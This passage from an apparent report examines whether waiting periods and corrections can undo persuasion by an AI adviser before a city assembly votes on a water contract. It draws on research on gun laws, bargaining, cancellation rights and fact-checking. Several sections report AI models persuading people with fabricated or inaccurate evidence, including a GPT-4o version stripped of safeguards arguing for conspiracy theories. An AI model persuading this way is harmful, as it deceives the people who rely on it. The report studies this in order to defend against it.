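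The average without the adviser is perhaps the weakest input, because the assembly has no control group. A poll before the conversations would give a starting value, but opinion can drift during the wait. In data that Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalyzed, belief in psychology myths drifted by 9.8 points among participants who received no correction. In the assembly, an upward drift of only 3 points, from 46 to 49, would turn the easy case into the hopeless one, while a downward drift to 43 would shorten the wait to about 20 days under the exponential.

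The calculation also assumes that the members do not go back to the adviser during the wait.

### Points on a scale are not votes

An average above 50 does not guarantee a majority. If 21 of the 51 members rate the contract at 75 and the other 30 rate it at 40, the average is 54, but only 21 members rate it above 50. If 26 members rate it at 55 and 25 rate it at 20, the average is only 38, but the contract passes by one vote.

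When opinions are spread evenly around the average, the average and the majority fall on the same side of 50, so the required waits still hold. But the number of votes that change depends on how widely opinions differ. Suppose ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 points and the adviser moves everyone by 12.9. The share of members above 50 rises from 42% to 67%, or about 13 votes in an assembly of 51. If the standard deviation is 10, so that more members are close to the middle, the same shift raises the share from 34% to 81%, or about 24 votes.

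The British experiments also show a smaller change in attitude scores than in the share of people who switched sides. Attitude was the average of three ratings from 0 to 100, and AI's lead over human persuaders on that scale was between 5 and 6 points. But among people who had at first opposed a proposal, the share who ended up supporting it was 16.5 percentage points higher after talking to an AI. Part of this difference arises because AI's lead was larger among opponents than among people who already agreed. Still, a designer who reads "12.9 points" as 12.9% of the votes could badly underestimate the adviser's effect on the result.

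A city applying the calculation to a real vote should therefore poll its members individually before they consult the adviser, and count how many are close enough to the line for the adviser to move them across it. Two hostile camps that average 46 would require a different wait from 51 undecided people with the same average.

### What the wait costs

A wait that is long enough to change the result may still do more harm than good. An empty wait weakens support for good contracts as well as bad ones, and it delays all of them. Over a large number of decisions,

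net benefit = losses avoided − gains forgone − cost of delay

The wait prevents losses by stopping bad contracts, but it also stops some good contracts, whose gains are lost, and makes the good contracts that still go through less valuable by delaying them.

As an invented example, suppose 100 cities consider contracts like the water deal, and all 100 assemblies would approve on day zero because of their AI advisers. Twenty of the contracts are bad and would each cost the city $40 million. The other 80 are good and would each bring the city a gain of $10 million. Every day of delay costs a city with a good contract $50,000 in leaks and emergency repairs, so a 39-day wait costs it $1.95 million. The table shows four possible results of that wait, in millions of dollars.

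| Situation | Bad contracts stopped | Good contracts stopped | Losses avoided | Gains forgone | Cost of delay | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members' earlier opinions were fairly good | 10 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 400 | 80 | 140 | +180 |
| Earlier opinions were no better than chance | 6 of 20 | 24 of 80 | 240 | 240 | 109 | −109 |
| Most assemblies were close to 50 before the advice | 2 of 20 | 4 of 80 | 80 | 40 | 148 | −108 |
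| The influence does not fade | 0 of 20 | 0 of 80 | 0 | 0 | 156 | −156 |

The wait is clearly worthwhile in the first situation. The members had sensible doubts about the bad contracts before the adviser persuaded them, and they vote according to those doubts again as its influence fades.

In the second situation, the influence fades as it should, but the cities still lose money. The wait stops 30% of the bad contracts and 30% of the good ones, because the members could not tell them apart even before the advice. With these amounts, stopping one bad contract saves as much as stopping four good ones loses. The wait stops four good contracts for each bad one, so the savings and losses cancel out, and the cities lose the cost of the delay.

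In the third case, enough influence remains on day 39 to decide most of the votes. The rule might look successful in a survey, since 69% of the effect is gone, but it changes few decisions. A longer wait would help only if the effect kept fading, and the disadvantages of delay grow every day.

The cost of delay can reverse even the favorable result. In the first situation, the 39-day wait costs a city more than it saves once a day of delay costs more than about $114,000. At $50,000 a day, the same ten bad contracts and eight good ones would justify a wait of up to 88 days.

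The choice of curve therefore also affects the cost. If fading follows the power law, the same result takes 71 days and the net benefit falls from $180 million to about $64 million. A one-point margin would need a wait of 203 days, which would lose about $11 million even if it stopped all twenty bad contracts and only eight good ones.

The later days of a wait also remove less of the adviser's influence than the early ones, though each day costs the city the same $50,000. Under the exponential, the first day removes 0.40 points, the thirty-first removes 0.16 and the sixty-first removes 0.06. Under the power law, the first day removes 2.2 points and the thirty-first only 0.04.

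## What existing waiting periods have achieved

The cost comparison for the water contract used invented numbers for how many bad contracts a waiting period would stop. Governments have delayed individual decisions for decades, and researchers have counted gun deaths and canceled sales under these rules. Other researchers have made people wait in experiments. The delays with the clearest effects on behavior interrupted anger or a crisis. An assembly member who calmly believes what the adviser told her is in a different position, so anyone designing a waiting period for her needs to know why each delay worked before relying on those results.

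### Handgun waiting periods

Handgun waiting periods require a delay, typically of two to seven days, between starting a purchase and receiving the gun, so that rage or a suicidal impulse has time to pass.

Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017), in *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, used every change in US state waiting-period laws from 1970 to 2014. Counting Washington, D.C., 44 states had such a law at some point in those years. If gun homicides fall by 20% in a state that introduces a wait and by 5% over the same years in states that change nothing, the method attributes the extra fall to the wait. Economists call this *difference-in-differences*. In simplified form, the equation is

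ln(r) = state + year + β × W + γ × B + controls

Here r is the yearly number of gun homicides or gun suicides per 100,000 adults. W is 1 in years when the state has a waiting period and 0 otherwise, and B is defined the same way for background checks. The state term accounts for lasting differences between states, and the year term accounts for changes that affect the whole country. A β of about −0.19 means 17% fewer deaths.

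The researchers then repeated the analysis for 1990 to 1998, a period in which the federal Brady Act imposed a waiting period on some states. From February 1994 to November 1998, the act required background checks and a five-day wait for handguns bought from licensed dealers. The wait was new in 19 states, while the others already had one or used an instant check. The 19 states did not choose the timing, so the wait is less likely to have been a response to a local trend in violence.

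| | All changes, 1970–2014 | Changes due to the Brady Act, 1990–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Gun homicides | 17% fewer, or about 36 a year in an average state | 17% fewer, or about 39 a year |
| Gun suicides | 7% to 11% fewer, or 22 to 35 a year | 6% fewer, or 17 a year |
| Homicides without a gun | No significant change | No significant change |

The homicide result held in every version of the analysis, but the suicide result did not hold when the researchers allowed each state its own long-run trend.

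The main weakness is that Luca and colleagues could not measure everything else that changed from state to state. They give policing tactics, drug use and exposure to lead as examples. The Brady Act also introduced the waiting period and the background check together. Luca and colleagues estimated the effect of checks separately, but that estimate varied between versions of the analysis, so some of the benefit credited to waiting may have come from the checks.

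### Later evidence on guns

Later research supports the effect on suicides more firmly than the effect on homicides. A 2025 study by Arnold and Priestley, summarized in ICPSR's *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates*, found about 5% fewer gun suicides and 2% fewer suicides overall. *The Effects of Waiting Periods on Firearm Suicides in the U.S* (Hadah and Compta, 2021) estimates that the laws prevent 1.3 gun suicides per 100,000 men. A review cited in *Imperfect Synthetic Controls* rates the evidence on gun suicides as "moderate".

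Some older results were weaker. Macapagal notes that Ludwig and Cook's 2000 study of the Brady Act found a significant fall in gun suicides only among people aged 55 and over. But Ludwig and Cook had counted some states that already had a waiting period as newly affected, and Luca and colleagues classified 16 states differently.

*State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* (2024) reports clearer results for groups of gun laws than for single laws, whose estimated effects were often small and uncertain. Restrictions on buying and possessing guns were associated with 12% fewer gun suicides, but the fall in gun homicides came entirely from rules on how people use and store guns. Waiting periods restrict buying, so these results don't support the 17% figure for homicides.

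The research organization RAND (2026) covered 207 studies in the fifth edition of its review of gun laws. We Are The Mighty reports that a RAND review links waiting periods to fewer suicides and a reduction in some homicides.

Effective waiting periods seem to be short. *Trends and Disparities in Non-fatal Firearm Injuries among Working-Age Adults* reports that state waits range from 3 to 14 days and that waits of 2 to 7 days reduced gun deaths most. This would make sense if the delay works by letting an emotion pass, because waiting longer would add little once the buyer is calm.

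### Fewer deaths without changed minds

A fall in gun deaths doesn't show that buyers changed their minds. Luca and colleagues suggest three ways a delay could work: the emotion may pass, the opportunity for violence may pass while the buyer is as angry as before, or someone with a bad but short-lived motive may not bother to buy a gun at all. Their data are yearly deaths per state, which cannot separate these possibilities.

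Delaying access to a gun can save a suicidal person's life even if the intention remains. According to *Evidence for Public Policies to Prevent Suicide Death in the United States*, attempts with a gun are the most likely to be fatal, so a person who cannot get one in time is more likely to survive. In some versions of Luca and colleagues' analysis, suicides by other methods appeared to offset part of the fall in gun suicides. Saving lives is a good reason to have the law, but it is not evidence that people think better after waiting.

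Arnold and Priestley's results also show that the delay has to be hard to avoid. The laws had their largest effect in counties at least 50 miles from a state border, probably because people who lived closer could buy a gun in a neighboring state that had no wait.

A handgun waiting period can be worth having if it stops a few people at their worst moment, even if almost every other buyer's plans stay the same. If an average state had 100,000 handgun buyers a year (an invented figure), 36 fewer homicides would be about one for every 2,800 buyers. A waiting period before a vote, by contrast, has to change enough members' votes to change the majority.

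### Ten minutes before rejecting an offer

Experiments can measure how a delay affects a decision more directly than death statistics can. Economists have mostly used the *ultimatum game*, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. People often reject low offers even though this costs them money, and studies of brain activity link these rejections to anger and disgust.

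In *Let me sleep on it* (Grimm and Mengel, 2010), 168 students in Maastricht played for €10 and filled in a questionnaire that took about ten minutes. In one condition, responders decided as soon as they saw the offer and filled in the questionnaire afterward. In the other, they filled in the questionnaire after seeing the offer but before deciding.

| Offer | Accepted without delay | Accepted after about ten minutes |
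|---|---|---|
| €1 of €10 | 0% | 66% |
| €2 of €10 | 16% | 75% |

Acceptance of higher offers did not change significantly. Some participants answered trivial questions, such as their favorite color, while others solved puzzles or gave opinions on social justice. Grimm and Mengel found no difference between these groups, so the content of the questions probably did not cause the effect.

The experiment was small, with 42 responders in each condition, and the result comes only from those who happened to get a low offer. Bieleke, Gollwitzer and colleagues (2017) cite a second experiment in which a pause raised acceptance and another in which time pressure lowered it. The direction of the effect is therefore fairly credible, even if its size is not.

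It is less clear that the responders decided better after the delay. They earned more when they accepted, but their anger had also protected them from bad offers. Without a delay, a proposer who offered €1 got nothing. With the delay, the same offer earned the proposer about €5.90 on average (66% of €9). Proposers knew about the delay in advance and offered somewhat less when there was one. Calming one side of a negotiation can therefore help the other, and a city that is right to be angry about a contract would lose some protection against bad terms by cooling off.

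### A day to reconsider

A longer delay had a much smaller effect in another experiment. Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz (2008), in *Cooling-Off in Negotiations*, ran a version of the game online with 1,250 participants, most of them German students. Proposers could offer an even split of ten units or keep eight and offer two. Responders decided immediately, then learned that they would get an email 24 hours later and could change their answer.

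In one condition, each unit was worth €1 in cash. In the other, it was a lottery ticket with an average value of €1 and a chance to win €500. The researchers used the lottery to make the stakes feel high without paying everyone large sums.

| Responders offered two of ten units | Rejected at first | Rejected after 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Cash (94 people) | 43% | 39% |
| Lottery tickets (112 people) | 28% | 21% |

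Oechssler and colleagues have only thin evidence for their conclusion that cooling off works when people think the stakes are high. In the lottery condition, 11 people switched from rejecting to accepting and 3 switched the other way. Their one-sided test gives a p-value of 0.029, but the usual two-sided version gives about 0.057, just above the conventional limit of 0.05. In the cash condition, 9 people switched to accepting and 6 to rejecting. Acceptance rose by 7 percentage points with the lottery and 3 with cash, but with so few switches, the true effect could easily be the same in both conditions.

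The participants' own explanations suggest that the delay gave some of them time to think about the money. Of the 11 people in the lottery condition who came to accept, 9 gave reasons such as two tickets being better than none. But when asked how they had felt at the final decision, people with an unfair offer still reported more anger than people with an even split.

A day of reflection changed far fewer answers than ten minutes did, although it should allow more cooling. One possible reason is that Grimm and Mengel's responders had not yet answered when the delay began, while those given a day had already answered and would have had to reverse their decision. A waiting period differs from a cancellation right in the same way. But the experiments also differed in other ways. In Maastricht, 84% of responders rejected an offer of €2 when they had to answer at once, compared with 43% in the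 online cash condition, so there was more anger to cool. A clean test would randomly assign people to wait before deciding or to reconsider afterward, with the same offers and length of delay.

### The right to cancel a sale

Cancellation rights for doorstep sales tested this reluctance to reverse a decision on a much larger scale. England introduced one in 1964, and several US states followed. In 1971 the US Federal Trade Commission gave buyers three days to cancel purchases made at home. Supporters argued that people sign contracts to get rid of a persistent salesperson, or because they feel they owe a guest something, and would cancel once the pressure was gone. Senator Frank Moss told the Commission that high-pressure selling would become pointless if the purchase had to make as much sense after mature reflection.

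Few buyers use their right to cancel during a cooling-off period. For *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (2014), Sovern surveyed businesses that must offer this right. Among sellers who gave buyers only a written notice, 53% said that no buyer had ever canceled, compared with 27% of those who also told buyers in person. Sellers who did both were more than twice as likely to report that over 1% of their customers canceled. Only five of the businesses had more than 10% of their customers cancel, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Consumers rarely use the right to cancel a contract* (2014).

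The survey relies on sellers' own reports, and sellers who oppose the rule have reasons to distort their answers in either direction. Sellers also chose whether to tell buyers aloud about the right to cancel. Those who did may be more honest in general, or may sell things that people are more likely to regret, so the survey does not prove that telling buyers aloud causes more cancellations.

Low use of the right to cancel could also mean that it works. In Marketplace's *Cooling off periods give consumers certain rights to change their mind* (2024), Sovern says sellers may have responded by offering better deals, giving buyers less reason to cancel. But in his own article, he thinks cancellations are probably too rare to deter bad selling. More than four fifths of the sellers who answered the question said the right had cost them little or nothing, and sellers who lose almost no sales have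 little reason to change how they sell.

### Why so few buyers cancel

Sovern told the Philadelphia newspaper that buyers often do not realize they want to get out until the period is over. They may need weeks of use to find out that the goods are poor, and nothing happens in the first three days to contradict the sales pitch. A three-day period would have the same problem with advice from an AI. Between 68% and 91% of an AI's influence on a policy opinion would remain after three days, according to the curves fitted to the British results in the previous section. A person who could cancel only during those days would decide whether to do so while still largely persuaded.

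Inertia is another explanation for why people don't cancel. Australians have ten days to cancel purchases from doorstep sellers and telemarketers who approached them uninvited. Paul Harrison, a marketing professor, ran an experiment comparing this rule with an *opt-in*, under which the sale goes ahead only if the buyer confirms it later. Consumer Action (2016), the campaign group that commissioned the experiment, reports that none of the participants who could cancel changed their decision. Harrison adds in *Cooling-off periods for consumers don’t work* that people stayed with their first choice even when they considered the alternative better. About 30% responded only when the seller contacted them to ask whether they still wanted to opt in.

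A result of exactly zero is surprising, and the group that funded the research was already campaigning against telemarketers. But the research compared the two rules directly, and Sovern found the same pattern among real sellers. In Consumer Action's *Cooling off doesn't work*, Harrison attributes the result to inertia, meaning that people rarely act to undo a decision they have made.

An industry representative disagreed in The New Daily's *Telemarketers are using cooling-off periods against us* (2016). She said complaints about door-to-door sales came to "0.0004 per cent, about four in 10,000", two figures that differ by a factor of 100. Even the larger figure would be a poor measure of regret, since a buyer who is too passive to cancel is probably also too passive to complain.

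A cancellation right may even help the seller. *The unintended consequence of doorstep consumer protection* links this risk to reciprocation and consistency. A salesperson who presents the right as a generous offer may make the buyer feel obliged to sign in return, and a buyer who has signed may want to stay consistent with that choice. People may also sign more readily because they believe they can cancel later.

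### When people have already made up their minds

Waiting periods imposed on people who are already sure are the closest parallel to a waiting period for an influence that does not fade. Grossmann's list includes some of these, such as the waiting periods for divorce and sterilization. A person may have thought about either for years before applying, and will then be as convinced at the end of the wait as at the start.

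A waiting period for divorce can look effective in official statistics even when it has changed nobody's mind. Suppose that 100 couples apply for divorce every month and that a country introduces a one-month wait in January. January's applicants now divorce in February, and December's divorce the following January. The registry therefore records 1,100 divorces in the first year instead of 1,200, a fall of 8%, although every couple goes through with it. In the second year the number returns to 1,200.

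Suppose instead that the second-year figure is 1,140, so that 60 couples are missing. Some may have reconciled. Others may have given up because a second appointment cost them a day's wages, or may have separated without a divorce. Only the couples who reconciled changed their minds, but every missing couple lowers the divorce rate by the same amount. This matters for judging the rule, because a wait that works through inconvenience will stop the poorest and busiest applicants, whose decisions may be as sound as anyone's.

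Researchers could separate these groups by asking applicants on the first day how sure they are, and then interviewing those who drop out. Couples who dropped out only because of an obstacle would be more likely to apply again later. A stronger test would compare two appointments a month apart with two in the same week. Both schedules require a second trip, so any difference in results comes from the extra time.

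The courts have also treated such waits mainly as obstacles. In *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), the US Supreme Court ruled that states could not place an "undue burden" on access to abortion. Waiting periods generally passed this test until the Court overturned the ruling. A law can pass such a test because the wait is easy to bear, even if it has never changed a decision.

In the online bargaining experiment, 135 responders accepted the unfair offer at first and 71 rejected it. A day later, 28% of those who had rejected it switched, compared with 7% of those who had accepted it. If rejecting was more often the angry choice, as research on emotion in this game suggests, then responders who made the calmer choice switched about a quarter as often. The stakes were tiny, and the researchers counted the 7% of responders who did not return as having kept their answer. Still, the pattern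 is what we would expect if a day of waiting mainly affects choices made in anger.

### Whether others trust a delayed choice more

Waiting periods could also indirectly benefit people by giving them more freedom to take risks, if courts, regulators or voters trust a decision more because the person waited before making it. Grossmann tested this in the United States in November 2023 with 2,702 people who set rules for somebody else.

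The player could open up to 25 boxes. Each contained $20, but one, chosen at random, wiped out everything the player had won. Each rule-maker could limit how many boxes their player opened. Three groups of rule-makers differed only in when their player would decide.

| The player | Average maximum allowed | Boxes that rule-makers expected the average player to open |
|---|---|---|
| decides at once | 17.4 | 12.2 |
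| waits a day | 17.7 | 11.1 |
| decides at once, may revise after a day | 17.3 | 10.9 |

The rule-makers thought a player should open about 9.6 boxes and expected the delay to bring the player's choice closer to that number. Yet they gave the player no more freedom when there was a delay. The maximum number of boxes they allowed differed by 0.33 between waiting and deciding at once (95% interval −0.47 to 1.13). Grossmann's equivalence test ruled out a difference of 1.5 boxes or more.

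A fourth group could choose to impose the one-day wait in addition to a maximum. About 39% did, but they set the same maximum as everyone else. As a result, the share of rule-makers who restricted the player in some way rose from 68% to 78%. Grossmann concludes that people use waiting periods in addition to stricter rules, not as a gentler replacement.

He suggests that a maximum would restrict only extreme risk-takers, while a wait might correct the smaller mistakes of ordinary players. The average maximum was well above what the rule-makers expected a typical player to open, but he could not confirm his explanation because he asked only about the average player. The gun research gives some reason for doubt, since the benefits of waiting periods there come from rare and extreme cases.

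The rule-makers' preference for caution also wasn't obviously right. A player who opens n boxes earns 20n × (25 − n)/25 dollars on average. This average is highest at 12 or 13 boxes ($124.80) and slightly lower at 11 ($123.20). The expected change from about 12 boxes to 11 would have slightly reduced the player's average earnings and lowered the risk of losing everything from about 49% to 45%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much the player dislikes risk.

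The experiment measured what people expect from a delay, and only four people played the game, so it does not show whether waiting changes risky choices. The game is also calm, and Grossmann warns that the result may not apply to guns or abortion. The result is more relevant to the water contract, because members would also weigh its risks calmly. A regulator who already wants to limit the length of such contracts would probably keep that limit even if the assembly had to wait thirty days.

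### What carries over to a calm and lasting belief

| Finding | Does it apply to a member whom an AI has calmly persuaded? |
|---|---|
| A wait of a few days reduces gun suicides, and perhaps gun homicides | No. The crisis passes within days, but the belief may last for months |
| People accept more low offers after a ten-minute delay | Only if the adviser made the member angry or afraid |
| Few people reverse a decision during a cancellation period | Yes, and probably more strongly |
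| A delay prevents less where people can easily avoid it | Yes |
| A delay can reduce a total without changing any minds | Yes |
| Rule-makers do not relax other limits because of a delay | Probably, though the evidence comes from one game |

The gun studies are the strongest evidence that waiting periods can work, but also the easiest to misapply, because a week may be enough for a gun purchase and still be too short for a contract. By the same fitted curves, 57% to 80% of the adviser's influence would remain after a week. If the adviser had moved average support by 12.9 points, between 7 and 10 points would be left when the members voted.

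The evidence on inertia applies here too, because inertia does not depend on the reason for the original decision. A buyer who signed under pressure at least has a motive to cancel once the salesperson has left, but a member who still believes the adviser has no such motive, so the first vote would probably stand even if the assembly had thirty days to revoke it. A rule that the contract lapses unless members vote for it again would protect the city better, provided some of them have changed their minds by then.

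The city could easily confuse obstacles with changed minds too. If the operator's offer expires on day 25, a thirty-day wait prevents the contract. The city would count it among the contracts stopped by its waiting period, even though all 51 members might still favor signing.

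## What should happen during the wait

The waiting periods with the clearest effects gave anger or a crisis time to pass, but the assembly members are calm. If the city did nothing during the thirty days, an estimated 4 or 5 points of the adviser's influence would remain, and perhaps all of it where the adviser changed a factual belief. The effect of the wait therefore depends mostly on how the city uses the time. It can let someone argue against the contract, send people to check the adviser's claims, and remind members of what the checks found. Some of these measures can weaken bad advice more than good advice, whereas fading weakens both alike.

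### Hearing the other side

In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman report two experiments, one of them about the Patriot Act, a US antiterrorism law, in which people received opposing messages either together or days or weeks apart. Messages that arrived together canceled each other out. When they arrived at different times, most people gave more weight to the latest message because the effect of the earlier one had faded. But people who thought carefully about each message as it came had more stable opinions and gave more weight to what they had heard first.

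The date of the opposing speech can therefore decide the vote on the water contract. Suppose an opponent is exactly as persuasive as the adviser and moves members 12.9 points the other way, that the two effects add up, and that 39% of an effect remains after thirty days. If the opponent speaks on day zero, both effects shrink together, and the average on day thirty is what it would have been without either speaker. If she speaks just before the vote, her effect is still 12.9 points while the adviser's has shrunk to 5, so the average ends up 7.9 points lower than it would have been without them. An assembly that would have averaged 53 would then average about 45 and reject the contract because the opponent spoke last.

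If the adviser's influence does not fade at all, this problem disappears, because the opponent's 12.9-point effect would cancel the adviser's 12.9-point effect whenever the opponent speaks. But members who know they must vote may think carefully and hold on to the first message, and then an opponent who speaks late would have too little effect. The city can't tell in advance which members will do this. It could let the opponent speak early, before opinions settle, and then have both sides restate their case in one session right before the vote.

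It also matters who argues the other side. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, elite debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, compared with about 12.9 for AI, and made roughly 3 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 37. If such a debater answered the adviser on the same day and the two effects simply added, the adviser's net effect would be 4.6 points. An assembly that would have averaged 46 would then average 50.6, still in favor. A second AI, given the same time and told to argue against the contract, would match the adviser more evenly, but it would also give members dozens of new claims that nobody has checked.

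An opposing case can also backfire. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), people discussed policy choices with a chatbot that gave only factual information but framed it around a particular value. Some participants whose position clashed with that value said they had become more committed to their position. A member who cares mainly about keeping taxes low may hold their view more firmly if the opponent talks only about public ownership, so the opponent should also address the contract's effect on taxes.

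### Correcting what an AI argued

Counter-persuasion can also respond directly to what the adviser told people. The best test of this is Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They recruited Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory (they rated it between 25 and 75 out of 100). About half of them talked to a version of GPT-4o that argued for the theory and was allowed to invent evidence. The first experiment (1,092 participants) used a version without its safeguards, and the second (814 participants) used the standard version.

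Afterward, these participants read a notice that the AI may have used false or fabricated information. They then talked to a fresh copy of GPT-4o, which had the full text of the first conversation and instructions to find and rebut each false claim.

| Version of GPT-4o that argued for the theory | Change in belief after its arguments | Change after the correction | Final belief compared with the start |
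|---|---|---|---|
| Without safeguards | +13.6 points | −19.2 points | −5.8 points |
| Standard | +11.9 points | −15.4 points | −3.2 points |

(The rows do not add up exactly because some of the figures adjust for initial belief.)

The correction removed all of the AI's effect within minutes and left people more skeptical than at the start. Waiting without a correction could at best have returned them to their original level of skepticism.

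Another experiment in the same article tested whether correction also undoes persuasion toward the truth. Its 1,272 participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 or Grok 4, which argued either for or against the theory, and then all had the corrective conversation. That conversation again reversed the effect of arguments for the theory, but the effect of arguments against it survived. Nine in ten of the theories in these experiments were false, so the correction mostly undid persuasion toward error and left persuasion toward the truth in place, which fading cannot do.

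Several things made these corrections easier than the city's task would be:

- The researchers knew that the first AI had misled people and told them so. The notice alone may have produced part of the drop, because no group read it without also having the corrective conversation.
- The second AI could read the instructions given to the first one, so it knew what to look for.
- The subjects were famous theories about which models know a great deal, unlike the private accounts of a water company.
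- The researchers measured belief only right after the correction, so nobody knows how much of the reversal would have lasted a month.

A 2019 meta-analysis by Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections reduce the influence of misinformation but don't fully erase it. People keep reasoning from a claim after someone has retracted it, which psychologists call the *continued influence effect* (*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, 2025). A member might accept that the adviser's figure for repairs was wrong and still feel that the city cannot afford them. The checkers should therefore supply the right figure and work out how it affects the case for signing, rather than only strike out the wrong one.

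Fully correcting people's beliefs may not change their votes. *Errata for Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections* gives a corrected comparison from the 2020 US election. Fact-checks moved beliefs about thirteen times as far as they moved feelings toward the people and institutions the claims concerned, which shifted by only 0.8 of a point. A contract stirs less emotion than a presidential candidate, so the gap may be smaller for the assembly. Still, if a city corrects every figure and support doesn't change, it shouldn't conclude that members ignored the corrections, because they may have other reasons for their view.

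### Why members cannot filter out false claims by thinking

A cheaper plan would be to ask members to spend the thirty days thinking the advice over. That would work only if they could tell, at least roughly, which parts of it were false, and people who have just talked to a persuasive AI seem almost unable to do so.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* checked each persuader's claims with an automated fact-checker that searched the web, and asked participants whether their partner had "lied or made things up". The correlation between the share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate and participants' sense of having been lied to was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If both measures follow bell curves, someone who picked the more dishonest-seeming of two conversations would find the less accurate one about 52% of the time. Taking the majority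 of 51 independent guesses would raise that only to about 59%, and people who all used the same adviser would not be guessing independently.

Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated as accurate ones with how far people's views shifted and with their feeling of having learned a lot. Across persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did.

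The conspiracy experiments support the same conclusion. In the first one, another AI rated 26.5% of the claims it checked as false when the model argued for the theory, and 11.8% when it argued against. Yet participants rated the arguments for the theory as stronger on average, at 4.11 out of 5 compared with 3.84. They also judged the model equally unbiased whichever side it argued.

All these ratings were collected right after the conversation, so they don't show what people would notice after a month of thought. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* cites evidence that asking people to deliberate lowers their belief in false news headlines. But a false headline often conflicts with things the reader already knows. If the adviser says that replacing the pipes would cost $300 million, a member who thinks hard may notice that this contradicts something else it said, but she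 can't work out by thinking alone that the true cost is $180 million. Someone has to look at the pipes or the price lists, and if she does this herself, the wait involves more than thinking.

Correcting one falsehood won't teach members to catch the next one, either. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* also found that such conversations "build no lasting discernment skills". If members go back to the adviser during the wait, someone has to check the new claims too.

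### Pauses before acting on AI advice

Research on shorter delays also suggests that extra time helps mainly when people have a way to use it. Doctors and pilots have long used checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt hasty judgments. Designers of AI tools borrowed the idea for *cognitive forcing functions*, features that make people stop and think before they accept a recommendation. Some make users commit to an answer before seeing the AI's.

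*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) was an influential early test of this kind of intervention. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the intervention reduced people's acceptance of wrong AI advice (overreliance) more than showing them an explanation did. But users often found the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome. Assembly members who feel the same about a mandatory procedure will look for ways around it.

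*Adjust for Trust* (2025), a newer experiment, tested a pause of only ten seconds. The software showed its recommendation and then, if the user's trust in the AI was above 8 out of 10, made the user wait before deciding. This reduced overreliance and made final decisions more accurate. For users whose trust was below 5, the software delayed its advice by ten seconds and showed a message saying that the AI was thinking, but these users rejected good advice as often as before. So even a very short pause can help, at least for people who would otherwise accept the advice at once.

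Other results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a study of tools that warn people about manipulation by chatbots, describes an experiment in which 373 participants judged whether psychiatric patients were at risk of becoming violent. Three forcing interventions failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who did not enjoy effortful thinking. The paper also describes five studies, with 731 participants in total, where explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone.

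That last condition may explain much of the difference. A user can catch an error in ten seconds if they could have answered the question without help. A council member can't rebuild a utility's cost model in her spare time within thirty days, so she will probably accept the adviser's answer. The city can make checking easier by having a specialist do the hard part and give her something she can verify in minutes, such as the page of the accounts where the figure appears.

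These experiments mostly concern single recommendations, but the assembly got its advice through longer conversations with AI. *AI Watchdog* found no test of cognitive forcing as a defense against manipulation in such conversations.

### Reminders

The effect of a correction also fades, so if an auditor finds a serious error on day five, members may have drifted back to believing the adviser's version by day thirty. The late warning about the adviser's data, described earlier, has the same problem.

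*Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (Chae, Groeling and Song, 2026) reports two experiments, with 6,983 people, on how to slow this fading. In the first, people read true and false claims about American politicians, together with verdicts from the fact-checking organization PolitiFact. Their beliefs immediately became more accurate, but most of the improvement was gone two weeks later.

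The second experiment tested corrections of two misleading claims, that Donald Trump planned to cut Medicare and that Kamala Harris supported defunding the police. The researchers randomly varied the time between the fact-check and the later questions, and which people received *accuracy reminders*. These were short prompts to keep thinking about whether the claims were accurate, and they did not repeat the whole fact-check. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Extend the power of a fact-check with accuracy prompts*, the correction's effect weakened after about five to seven days, but people who got reminders were more likely to hold on to the correction for up to two weeks.

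Yonsei University's *Longitudinal dynamics of fact-checking and misinformation correction* (2026), a summary from Song's research group, offers the explanation that people may still remember the correction but no longer be thinking of it, so a brief prompt is enough to bring it back to mind. If that is right, a reminder can only help members recall a correction they have already received, and asking them to think about accuracy will do little about a false figure that nobody has checked.

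On this evidence, the clerk should send a reminder about every five days after each correction and another on the morning of the vote. The experiments covered only two weeks, so the benefit over a full month is a guess. The city could avoid much of the problem by presenting all the findings in the last week, but members would have little time to question the auditor or ask for a second check. A sensible compromise is to publish each finding when it is ready and review them all again just before the vote.

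The form of the correction may matter as much as the reminders. Text-based fact-checks lost most of their effect within weeks, while the effects of conversations that corrected conspiracy beliefs held up well for two months. In the Kirk experiment by Costello, Rabb and colleagues, a conversation also worked better than a list of facts. Differences in topic and measurement could explain part of the gap. But it would cost the city little to let each member question the auditor in person, as well as sending out a report.

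### A procedure for the water contract

The assembly could organize its thirty days as follows.

1. Keep the transcripts. The clerk saves every member's full conversation with the adviser, along with its instructions and any documents the operator supplied. The AI that corrected conspiracy beliefs had this material, and without it the checkers would depend on what members remember. Comparing the transcripts can also expose contradictions, for example if the adviser promised lower bills to one member and higher spending on pipes to another. Removing names before the checkers see the transcripts would make members less afraid to have asked naive questions.

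2. List the claims that carry the argument. At 37 claims per conversation, 51 members would have heard almost 1,900, though many would be repeats. The clerk asks each member for their main reasons for supporting or opposing the contract, finds the claims behind those reasons, and keeps the ones whose falsity would weaken the case for signing. This might leave a dozen.

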